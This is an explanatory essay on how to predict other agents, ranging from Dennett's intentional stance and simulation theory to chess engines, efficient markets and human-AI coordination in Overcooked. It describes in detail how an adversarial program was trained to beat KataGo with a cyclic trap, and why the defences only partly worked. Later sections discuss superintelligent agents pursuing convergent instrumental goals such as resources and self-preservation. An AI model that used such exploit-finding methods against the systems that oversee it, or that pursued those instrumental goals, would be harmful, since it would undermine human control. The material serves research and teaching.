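# How to predict what another agent will do: from reasoning about its goals to simulating it

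## Five strategies for predicting a system's behaviour

Philosophy of mind, game theory, cognitive science and artificial intelligence share the problem of predicting what another agent will do. A chess player tries to predict an opponent's reply by thinking about what the opponent wants and which moves would achieve it. A biologist tries to predict which way a worm will turn by thinking about its nerve cells and the signals that pass between them. For some systems, mostly computer programs, another option is to run a copy and watch what it does.

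The modeller is the person, program or institution that makes the prediction, and the target is the system whose behaviour it predicts. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of how AI programs do this, defines a model as a function that takes some part of the history observed so far and returns a prediction about the target. The prediction may be about the target's next action, its present goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to, such as defensive or aggressive play. For actions, the survey writes P(a | H) for the probability that the target chooses action a after history H. One action has probability 1 if the target always does the same thing after the same history, while several actions share the probability if the target randomises or makes slips, as people do.

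Predicting an action and predicting a result are different tasks. An action is a step the target takes, such as a single chess move. A result is a state of affairs that many sequences of steps could bring about, such as checkmate. A modeller can be good at predicting either one and very bad at predicting the other. Someone who knows a gambler's habits may be sure that he will bet on red but have no idea whether he will go home richer. Predictions can also fall between the exact action and the final result, and these coarser predictions are often easier to get right. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observed that nobody can foresee a stock trader's exact purchases, yet one may be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. He counted this vagueness as a strength, because vague predictions can form long chains. If the US Secretary of State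 announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve him of his duties, journalists would report it, editorial writers would comment on the reports, and readers would write letters about the editorials. These are safe predictions, yet nobody could make them using any practical extension of physics or biology.

### From goals to copies

*Relative Abstracted Agency* (Audere, 2023), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, arranges the ways of predicting a target along a spectrum, with reasoning from what the target wants at one end and running a copy of the target at the other.

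In outcome reasoning, which Audere calls "terminalizing", the modeller first asks which outcomes the target ranks highest. The modeller needs some idea of the target's utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them) and of its ability, but doesn't need to know how the target will reach those outcomes. An amateur can predict who will win a game against Magnus Carlsen without being able to predict Carlsen's tenth move. The modeller considers particular plans only to estimate the least the target will achieve. If the amateur can see one way for Carlsen to win a rook, Carlsen will presumably do at least that well.

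In projection, the modeller asks what it would do if it had the target's goals and resources. So it has to know those goals and resources, and it can foresee only plans that it is skilled enough to find itself. Audere gives the example of a competent chess player facing Stockfish, a very strong chess program, at a setting the player has a small but real chance of beating.

In psychological modelling ("psychologizing"), the modeller still considers what they would do themselves, but also considers where the target will depart from that and from what an ideal agent would do. This requires knowing the particular target's habits, weak spots and unusual strengths. Garry Kasparov, for example, offered material to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to steer the game towards slow positional play, because he thought the machine was good at calculation and weak at strategy.

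Mechanistic modelling ("mechanizing") predicts behaviour without assuming that the target chooses anything. Audere gives no question for this strategy, but an engineer's would fit: what process runs inside the target, and what will it do with this input? An approximate account of the process is enough. People who set up a fungus to solve a maze need to know how the fungus grows, not which route is best.

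In simulation, the modeller runs a faithful copy of the target, rather than an approximation, and observes what it does. This requires a nearly complete specification of the target and enough computing power to run it, but modellers need not understand what they are running. The post's examples are all idealised. One is AIXI, a mathematically defined agent with unlimited computing power, which can try out every program that might be producing what it observes.

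The strategies differ in how much they rely on the modeller's own intelligence. Projection and psychological modelling rely on it heavily, because the modeller has to search for good plans on the target's behalf. An amateur who bets on Carlsen to win needs very little of it.

Audere makes two claims about which strategy will predict best. The first is that a modeller that knows little about a complicated target usually does better to reason from the target's goals, because any modeller that fits inside the universe needs a large fraction of the information in the target to simulate it well. The "usually" is warranted because a modeller may treat something as a mechanism until it learns enough to see that the thing is pursuing goals, and only then switch to reasoning from them. The second claim is that outcome reasoning suits targets far more capable than the modeller, while mechanistic modelling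 or simulation suits far less capable ones.

Audere supports both claims with examples and no measurements, so they are hypotheses. The examples also tend to vary both things at once. Someone trying to predict a superintelligent machine is outmatched by it and ignorant of its workings, and it is hard to say which of these makes outcome reasoning the best choice. Cases that pull the two apart are more informative. A worm is much less capable than the biologist who studies it, whatever the biologist happens to know about its nerve cells, and the developer of a large language model can read every number in it without being able to outthink it on every task. (Audere, who was partly worried about AI systems that model people closely enough to manipulate them, also proposed a ratio for measuring how far a target counts as an agent for a given modeller.)

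### Dennett's three stances

Many of these ideas were already old by 2023. One commenter on the post thought it unfortunate that Audere had probably not looked for earlier writing on the subject or the terms it used. The commenter's suggested reading included Dennett's "intentional stance" and *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, which summarises Dennett's argument for readers interested in AI alignment. Someone else asked Audere about changing the post's terms to match the earlier ones.

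*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict the same chess computer. From the physical stance, the modeller applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until a reply is printed. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless for a working computer, though it is the only stance that can predict a breakdown. From the design stance, the modeller ignores the hardware and follows the program, assuming that every part will do its job, so the prediction fails when something malfunctions. The best chess computers were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way, so an opponent had to use the intentional stance. From this stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal, then works out the best move given the machine's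 goals, the rules and the information it has. If the design has weaknesses, the prediction can fail.

*True Believers* gives a procedure for using the intentional stance. The predictor treats the target as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule, these are all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The predictor then works out which desires the target ought to have, and expects it to act to further them in the light of those beliefs. The procedure is almost too easy to apply, because it works even on a lectern. If we credit the lectern with the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett answers that treating the lectern this way gives us no predictive power we did not already have,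 whereas with people, animals and chess computers the intentional stance is often the only practical method.

The stances correspond only roughly to Audere's spectrum. The physical stance is simulation if the modeller includes every detail, and mechanistic modelling if the modeller approximates. The design stance also fits under mechanistic modelling, but it assumes that parts have functions and perform them. Mechanistic modelling doesn't require this assumption, since one can model a jellyfish without any view of what its parts are for. The intentional stance covers both outcome reasoning and projection.

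The intentional stance differs from projection in that the modeller predicts the rational move, which is not necessarily the move it would make itself. In practice the two overlap, because a modeller has only its own judgment for finding the rational move. Dennett lists among the causes of failure that the computer's opponent may be worse than the computer at finding it, but he doesn't treat projection as a separate strategy. The distinction is needed when the player being predicted is much stronger, because the modeller can still predict the result when it can no longer predict the moves.

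Dennett also has no separate stance for predicting a target's errors. His modeller starts from perfect rationality and revises downward, and *True Believers* sets the harder cases of irrationality aside. For a person who becomes too unpredictable, the 1971 paper recommends a retreat to "a species of design stance", as when an asylum attendant manages a patient who obsessively resists every suggestion. Yet many errors are regular enough to predict while still reasoning from the target's goals. Programs for chess and similar games long relied on minimax, which chooses the move that does best against a flawless opponent. As Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers came to see that real players have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program that accounts for these limits can do better than minimax. A commenter on Audere's post gave the everyday example of a cat that wants the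 food behind a glass wall and meows at the wall when it could walk around it. Predicting the meowing requires knowing both the cat's goal and its mistake. So the complaint about missing references is fair, but Audere's list is more than a relabelling of Dennett's stances.

Dennett also considers a predictor far more able than the system it predicts. The philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested to him that advanced Martians might predict every human movement from physics alone, without thinking of people as having beliefs. Dennett imagines one of them in a predicting contest with an Earthling. Both hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull into the drive and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but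 only after calculating, among countless other things, that the car will brake at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. Audere would expect so superior a modeller to use this method, but it takes an absurd amount of computation. Dennett also argues that a Martian who used nothing else would miss a fact about the world: a stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any of indefinitely many finger movements, and the market will respond in about the same way to all of them.

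### Theory theory and simulation theory

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s over how people come to expect what someone else will do. One view, called theory theory, holds that people have a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a sample law: if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will decide to do it. If I know that you want a newspaper and that you believe a certain shop sells newspapers, I apply the law and conclude that you will go to that shop.

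Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in 1986, does not use the law. I imagine wanting the newspaper and believing what you believe, let my own decision-making run on these pretended inputs, and attribute the resulting decision to you. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. One can calculate from aerodynamics, or build and test a model aeroplane, which corresponds to using one's own mind as a model of another person's.

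Simulation theory describes projection, in which the modeller applies its own decision-making to the target's problem. It does not involve running a faithful copy of the other person's brain, which is what "simulation" means on Audere's spectrum. Gordon uses the word "projection" in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*. On his account, people begin by imposing their own perspective on the other person and then correct it wherever the predictions fail, which takes them some way towards psychological modelling.

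Gordon argues for starting there because a brain that already has a planning system can use it as a stand-in for other people's, and so doesn't need to learn and store a theory of planning. He doubts that he learned from observation that people avoid puddles. He thinks he more likely projected his own wish to stay dry. He also knows no rule for whether a runner in the hundred metres will go around a puddle on the track or straight through it, so he weighs the competing desires as if they were his own and decides based on the situation, including whether it is a practice run or a real race.

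If people predict others by simulating them, they should tend to credit others with their own knowledge and preferences, and they do. In one such error, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge, people assume that others know what they know. Simulation theorists treat this tendency as evidence for their view, but some researchers dispute the inference, and a bad theory of other minds could presumably produce the same mistake.

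Dennett made another argument against simulation theory in 1987, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on my knowledge of physics. Dennett asked why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different. Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that I am nothing like a bridge but very much like you, so a process running in me can stand in for the one running in you. Frank Jackson objected that the modeller must at least assume this likeness, and that this assumption is already a piece of theory. One answer to Jackson is that the likeness only has to exist and the modeller doesn't have to assume it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows chemistry.

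Many theorists now accept a mixture of simulation and theory. Heal, for example, limits simulation to rational steps from one thought to another. I need only imagine wanting sushi and knowing a sushi restaurant's number to predict that someone in that position will call it, but I need to know what a drug does to predict the state of mind of someone who has taken it.

Projection depends on a likeness between modeller and target, which Audere's two claims leave out. The exchange about the bridge points to this dependence, so it matters beyond the debate about people. A modeller could know a good deal about a target, roughly equal it in ability, and still go wrong by projecting if the two make decisions in different ways.

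### Accuracy and likelihood

Two common scores for comparing strategies are accuracy and likelihood. Accuracy is the share of occasions on which the target did what the model rated most probable. In chess, this is called move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the person played the model's top-rated move. Likelihood is the probability the model gave to what the target actually did. For a series of actions, it is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each one.

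Suppose a chess player opens three games by advancing the king's pawn and a fourth by advancing the queen's pawn. Before each game, each of four models assigns probabilities to these two moves.

| Model | Probability of king's pawn, games 1 to 3 | Probability of queen's pawn, game 4 | Accuracy | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.00 | 0.00 | 75% | 0 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.10 | 75% | 0.073 |
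| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.103 |
| Cautious | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.092 |

The moderate model's likelihood, for instance, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 0.103. The first three models have the same accuracy, since they all predicted the king's pawn every time, but their likelihoods differ. The certain model's likelihood is zero because it ruled out a move that was played. The cautious model predicted every game correctly but has a lower likelihood than the moderate one, because the probabilities it gave its predictions were never much above one half. Accuracy matters more to a player who has to prepare for one opening, while likelihood matters more to a player dividing study time between two openings, who needs reliable probabilities.

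Neither score means much unless we know how many answers were possible. Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical chess position are worth considering. If the player always chose one of those six, a modeller who identified them and picked one at random would be right about one time in six. A coin toss would name the winner of a game that cannot end in a draw about half the time. The same knowledge of the player can therefore produce a high score for predicting results and a low score for predicting moves.

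## Stronger chess engines and efficient markets: predicting results without predicting moves

An amateur who plays a strong chess engine can rarely guess its next move. She can find two or three moves that look sensible, and the engine sometimes plays one of them, but it often plays a move whose point she sees only ten moves later or never. She is still almost certain that she will lose. To predict that, she only needs to know that the engine chooses its moves to win and is far better at chess than she is.

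If she has so little idea of what the engine will do, what does she believe about it? The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) discusses this question in *Belief in Intelligence*, using a game between Garry Kasparov and Mr G, a grandmaster who is no contender for the world title. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell these levels apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for either man, the one that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects his prediction of the result but not of the moves. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and he will have been wrong if it doesn't.

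*The Futility of Intelligence*, another LessWrong post, argues that the word "intelligence" often adds nothing to a prediction. For example, predicting that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology is the same as predicting that it will invent nanotechnology. This criticism is fair when someone picks a feat first and then credits it to intelligence. It is weaker against the bet on Kasparov, because his past games are evidence of his skill and the next game can prove the bet wrong.

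### Vinge's principle

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and mathematics, recounts this episode in *Vingean uncertainty*. Another Arbital article, *Vinge's Principle*, generalizes the point to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

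If the amateur could always predict Deep Blue's moves, she could play as well as Deep Blue by making the move she predicted it would make in each position. She doesn't play that well, so she can't always predict its moves. For the same reason, Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to always foresee its moves when they built a machine that played better than they did.

The argument only rules out predicting every move. An amateur can still predict some of the engine's moves, such as an obvious recapture. The principle also doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where an adult already knows the best play. One reader of the Arbital article pointed out that a person could predict each move exactly by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. That is simulation, which requires no chess skill, though doing it by hand would take impossibly long. So the principle applies to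 anyone who has to predict a move by thinking about chess, in roughly the time a game allows.

Arbital calls the resulting state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As the amateur learns that her opponent is stronger than she thought, she becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how odd this combination is. At every turn of a game against Deep Blue, the amateur writes down a probability for each legal move. She can do this without bias however little she knows. If she gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, then over many such turns Deep Blue will play 5% of the moves she rated at 5%.

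Now she plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves in that position. Her predictions about the next move are therefore the same for both opponents. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

In theory, these two expectations contradict each other. The probability of any complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability that her opponent wins is the sum of the probabilities of all the games it wins. If the move probabilities are the same in every position, the chances of winning must be the same too. But the amateur cannot compute this sum, because with 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 10<sup>118</sup> ways to play 80 turns. She can hold both expectations, and is right to, because she is not what philosophers call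 logically omniscient, meaning that she does not know every consequence of what she believes.

An invented game much smaller than chess shows why the contradiction is only apparent. On each of ten turns, the player chooses between two doors, each labelled with a very long number. Exactly one of the two numbers is prime, and choosing the other door even once loses the game. A modeller who cannot test whether such long numbers are prime gives each door a probability of one half. An expert who can test them always wins, while a player who tosses a coin wins an average of one game in 1,024. The modeller's probabilities are reasonable for both players, yet the modeller can be certain that the expert will win and nearly certain that the coin-tosser will lose. A logically omniscient modeller would know which number was prime, and so would give the expert's choice a probability of 1 while still giving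 each of the coin-tosser's options one half.

The amateur also learns opposite things from a surprising move, depending on who makes it. Suppose the modeller at the doors has a rough test that is right nine times in ten, and the test points to the left door. A RandomBlue for this game would go left with probability 0.9. If RandomBlue goes right, the modeller concludes that RandomBlue has very probably lost, whereas if the expert goes right, the modeller concludes that the test was wrong.

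In chess, moves differ in value by degrees, and the amateur can infer more from a surprising move. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought poor instead of the one she thought best, it has calculated that its move is better than every alternative, including her favourite. Her favourite may have been worse than she believed, but the move she dismissed probably has merits that she missed, so she should now expect to lose faster than before. After an equally surprising move from RandomBlue, she should expect to win sooner.

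Even a very strong player can be unsure how good a surprising move is. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, began a three-game match against the program KataGo with a two-stone head start. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, reports that KataGo's second move was one people seldom play. Shin thought afterwards that it might have been a mistake worth about one point, but it made a month of his preparation useless, and he lost the game. If he was right, a slightly bad move was very effective against him because he hadn't prepared for it.

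### How sure should the amateur be?

Chess players measure differences in strength with Elo ratings, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is higher than another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. The formula gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, for a gap of 400 points and 1/1.01, or 0.99, for a gap of 800 points. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

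An expected score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws, and the formula does not distinguish between them. It also does not predict moves or account for special conditions, such as a stronger player starting without a queen. Each player has a single rating, whoever the opponent is, so if Anna is 400 points above Ben and Ben is 400 above Carl, Anna must be 800 above Carl. No rating can correctly predict both results for a player who beats Anna by exploiting one peculiar weakness of hers but loses to Carl.

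### What the prediction depends on

Yudkowsky also gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict whether the car will turn left or right at any junction, but he confidently predicts that it will reach the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough to follow it.

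The amateur at the chessboard likewise needs to know the engine's goal. If a prankster had reversed Deep Blue's scoring so that it tried to lose, all the evidence of its skill would have supported the opposite bet. (How a modeller can work out a goal from behaviour is a separate problem.)

She also needs evidence that the engine is better than she is, and the more evidence she has, the more confident her prediction should be. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating lead of only about 58 points. Someone who knew only the match result would have had little reason to bet heavily on Deep Blue in the next game.

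Finally, the result has to depend on ability. Skill doesn't help anyone call a fair coin toss, and two competent players of noughts and crosses will draw even if one is much cleverer than the other.

However, a target may not need superior intelligence for its results to be easier to predict than its actions. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing remarkable in the drive to the airport, since a thermostat poses the same puzzle. If he sets it to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but he can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. In each case, something selects actions for their effect on the result and adjusts them as circumstances change. This qualifies Audere's claim that outcome reasoning suits targets far more capable than the modeller. It can also work well on a far simpler target,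 provided that the target reliably corrects for disturbances.

### The attacks on KataGo

Betting on the stronger player can fail even in Go, where chance plays no part and both players see the whole board. At its usual settings, KataGo, which learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat it in 97% of games.

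They did this by training their program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Before each move, a Go program searches through possible continuations, and in ordinary self-play it assumes that its opponent would choose the same moves it would. Wang and colleagues instead had the adversary use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's likely replies. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked against a version of KataGo that did no search, and a rule against premature passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the protected version, which produced the "cyclic" attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of such a game, KataGo's network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over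 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Taken alone, its 97% score against KataGo would put it roughly 600 Elo points higher, but no set of ratings with one number per player fits all three results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

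KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but training it further restored much of its strength. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested this defence on later networks, along with two of their own, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design caused the weakness. In the table, "visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and every attack is a form of the cyclic attack.

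| Network under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest network of 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Strongest network of 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Training on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Training on cyclic positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Training on cyclic positions, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
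| Tseng and colleagues' version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Tseng and colleagues' version | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows do not form a trend. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research by the institute FAR.AI. The defences made attacks harder, and one new adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the programs trained against attacks learned to resist the ones they had seen and still lost to variants that a human would find no harder to answer. The vision transformer had trained only on games against itself, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect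 that self-play is the cause. In self-play, a program's opponent shares its blind spots and so is unlikely to expose them.

Volunteers are still training KataGo, and its training site announced a large new network in April 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of that network against a newly trained adversary.

A stronger player can also lose because its opponent's head start is too large, as the AI did in Shin's match after winning the first game. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He had said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three stones would give him the advantage. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts thought that even one win for him would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, and reports of the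 third describe patient play for territory, with no sign of a cyclic trap. Hardly anyone doubted that the AI was stronger, but the experts misjudged how many points the difference was worth, which nobody can work out from the results of even games.

In the second game, Shin also followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without an error, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Players had learned these long sequences from AI programs over the previous decade. For those moves, Shin was in much the same position as an adult playing noughts and crosses, so Vinge's principle barely applied.

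### Efficient markets

When a chess engine appears to blunder, the amateur should assume that she has misunderstood the move. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* generalises this by calling an agent efficient relative to a modeller if it makes no error that the modeller can systematically predict. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, though perhaps not relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. KataGo stopped being efficient relative to anyone who had learned the cyclic trick, although it played as well as before against everyone else.

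Arbital takes its main example of efficiency from the stock market. The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information. If traders could tell from public news that a share now selling at $100 would sell at $120 next month, they would buy it today and push the price up until the easy profit was gone. The remaining price movements are the ones they could not foresee. In the weak form of the hypothesis, according to OpenStax's finance textbook, the available information is the history of prices and trading, so studying charts is useless. The semi-strong form adds all public information, and the strong form adds private information. Most researchers find the strong form the least realistic, since insiders can sometimes profit from what they know.

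The argument for efficient markets is outcome reasoning applied to a crowd. The modeller assumes that traders want money and that some of them are quick and well informed, and concludes that a tip from the morning paper won't make anyone rich. This doesn't require predicting any individual trade or whether the price will go up or down.

The efficient-market hypothesis is harder to check than a prediction about chess, because nobody disputes who won a chess game. *Efficiency versus Equilibrium*, by O'Reilly, recounts an observation by Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the hypothesis, that every test of market efficiency also tests some theory of market equilibrium. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose a group of shares earns 12% a year when a standard theory of risk implies 8%. Investors may have priced the shares wrongly, or the extra 4% may fairly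 compensate them for a risk that the theory omits. Economists cannot tell which explanation is right from the returns alone.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that markets cannot be perfectly efficient when research costs money. If prices already reflected everything that research could reveal, investors would earn nothing by doing it and would stop, and prices would no longer reflect what they had stopped finding out. A working market therefore has to contain enough mispricing for investors to recover the cost of looking for it. Someone who only reads the news may be unable to find mispriced assets even when a firm that spends millions on data can.

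In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured what happens when such a finding becomes public. They studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. For each one, they compared the profit from trading on it in three periods: the years covered by the original paper's data, the years between the end of that data and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the first period, profits were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third. A strategy that had earned 1% a month in the original study would have earned about 0.74% and then 0.42%. The first drop gives an upper limit on how much of the original profit was a statistical fluke. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to investors who read the papers and traded on them. The published weakness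 was only partly corrected, as it was in KataGo. The remaining profits were larger where the shares were risky or hard to trade, which would discourage investors from exploiting them.

Someone who bet that an actively managed fund investing in large American companies would do worse than the S&P 500 would have been right 65% of the time in 2024 and about 90% of the time over 15 years, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, which compares funds with its own indices. Efficient prices are one explanation, but fees are another. All investors together own the market, so the average actively managed dollar must earn about what the market earns before costs, and less after fees. This would be true even if prices were quite irrational, so the prediction about funds is better supported than the efficient-market theory that people usually cite for it.

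Arbital warns against extending the analogy to companies. A firm can keep a chief executive for years while the whole market knows he is bad, and its share price jumps on the day he leaves. Traders who spot a mispriced share can profit by correcting the price, but they can't profit in the same way by replacing the executive, so he can keep his job. Setting a price is a matter of estimation, which markets do well, but choosing a strategy is a different task. According to Arbital, no known real agent outside very limited domains chooses strategies so well that people can never see an improvement.

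### A superintelligence with a known or unknown goal

Arbital applies this idea to machines that would be efficient relative to everyone. Its usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that values only paperclips. Suppose someone predicts that the machine will carry out a plan that yields a million paperclips, and we can think of another plan that yields two million. We should conclude that it won't carry out the first plan, unless ours has a flaw we missed or the first will yield more than we thought. It won't necessarily carry out our plan either, since it may have a better one. The amateur reasoned the same way about Deep Blue's surprising move. In both cases, the reasoning sets a minimum for what the target will achieve without identifying what it will do.

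A modeller who doesn't know an agent's goal may still predict some of the means it will use. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge, well-made alien machine. We might recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move energy without knowing what the energy was for. Many different goals require energy, materials and continued existence, so agents with very different goals should tend to pursue them. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. Similarly, a chess spectator may not know which attack a player is planning, but she expects the player not to give away a queen for nothing, because a queen helps with almost any plan.

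How much one can predict this way is in dispute. *Instrumental Divergence* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2024) examines what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. Gallow found a tendency towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more choices open. He found no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. But engineers do not choose a machine's goals at random, and a modeller who knows even roughly what a machine is for may be able to say much more about the means it will use.

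A broader objection is that the world is much less closed than chess, where the modeller knows every rule, the goal and all the possible results. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* treats this openness as an advantage for the machine, which could find solutions that people would not recognise even if they saw them, just as an eleventh-century reader would be baffled by the blueprint of an air conditioner. But openness also makes it less safe to predict that the machine will succeed. Results may depend on luck, on facts that nobody has yet observed, or on problems where more thought helps little. The article acknowledges that an advanced agent might do no better than a person on some very hard problems.

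Real machines may also be efficient in some respects and not in others. One reader of the article on efficiency objected that most discussions of AI risk concern systems that are smarter than people only in some ways, and the respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the argument needs. KataGo is one such uneven system, since it plays far above human level but falls for a trap that a novice can learn to avoid. It would be rash to count on finding such a trap in a more general system. Wang and colleagues had a fixed copy of KataGo and could play it as often as their computing budget allowed. People might not have these advantages against a machine that kept learning or that they faced only once.

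## A cooking game with human partners: expecting others to act as you would

An amateur cannot predict a strong chess engine's moves, but a player of about the same strength often can, by asking what they would play in its position. Chess programs traditionally predict replies in much the same way. In minimax search, a program lists its possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Because it finds that reply with the same search and scoring it uses for its own moves, it projects its own judgement onto an opponent with the opposite goal.

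*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares opponents with partners using a tree in which each player moves once. In the version below, the program goes left or right, then the other player goes left or right. The numbers are the program's payoffs.

| Program's move | Payoff if the other player goes left | Payoff if the other player goes right |
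|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

An opponent wants the program's payoff to be low, so the program predicts a payoff of 1 if it goes left and 3 if it goes right. It goes right. If the opponent then blunders by going right too, the program gets 7. Its prediction was wrong, but it lost only the chance of getting 8.

Now suppose the other player is a partner who receives the same payoff. The program predicts that its partner will pick the higher number, so it goes left, which would give both players 8. If the partner goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the tree. When the partner makes mistakes with probability p, going left is worth 8 − 7p on average and going right is worth 7 − 4p, so going right is better if the partner errs more than a third of the time.

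Minimax protects a program only if the program scores positions correctly. KataGo also modeled its opponents as playing the way it would, and it lost to the cyclic attack because it scored the positions incorrectly.

*Relative Abstracted Agency* lists self-play, which is how KataGo trained, as another example of projection. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, successful self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A program that plays its half of the pair is guaranteed a minimum average payoff against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because they often have many equilibria and a new partner may be playing a different one.

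### The Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about chefs sharing a kitchen. Two players on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens make cooperation difficult in different ways. One is so cramped that players easily collide. Another is a ring, so the players must agree on which way to walk around it. In a third, neither player can make and serve soup alone.

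Three of the programs used no information about people. One trained by self-play, with copies of itself, and another trained in a small population of similar programs. The third was a planner, which worked out the best joint plan for both players, took its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. The planner is the clearest case of projection, because it explicitly assumes that its partner will follow the joint plan it has chosen. The self-play program has learned responses that work well only if its partner behaves as it does, though it may not contain an explicit prediction that the partner will.

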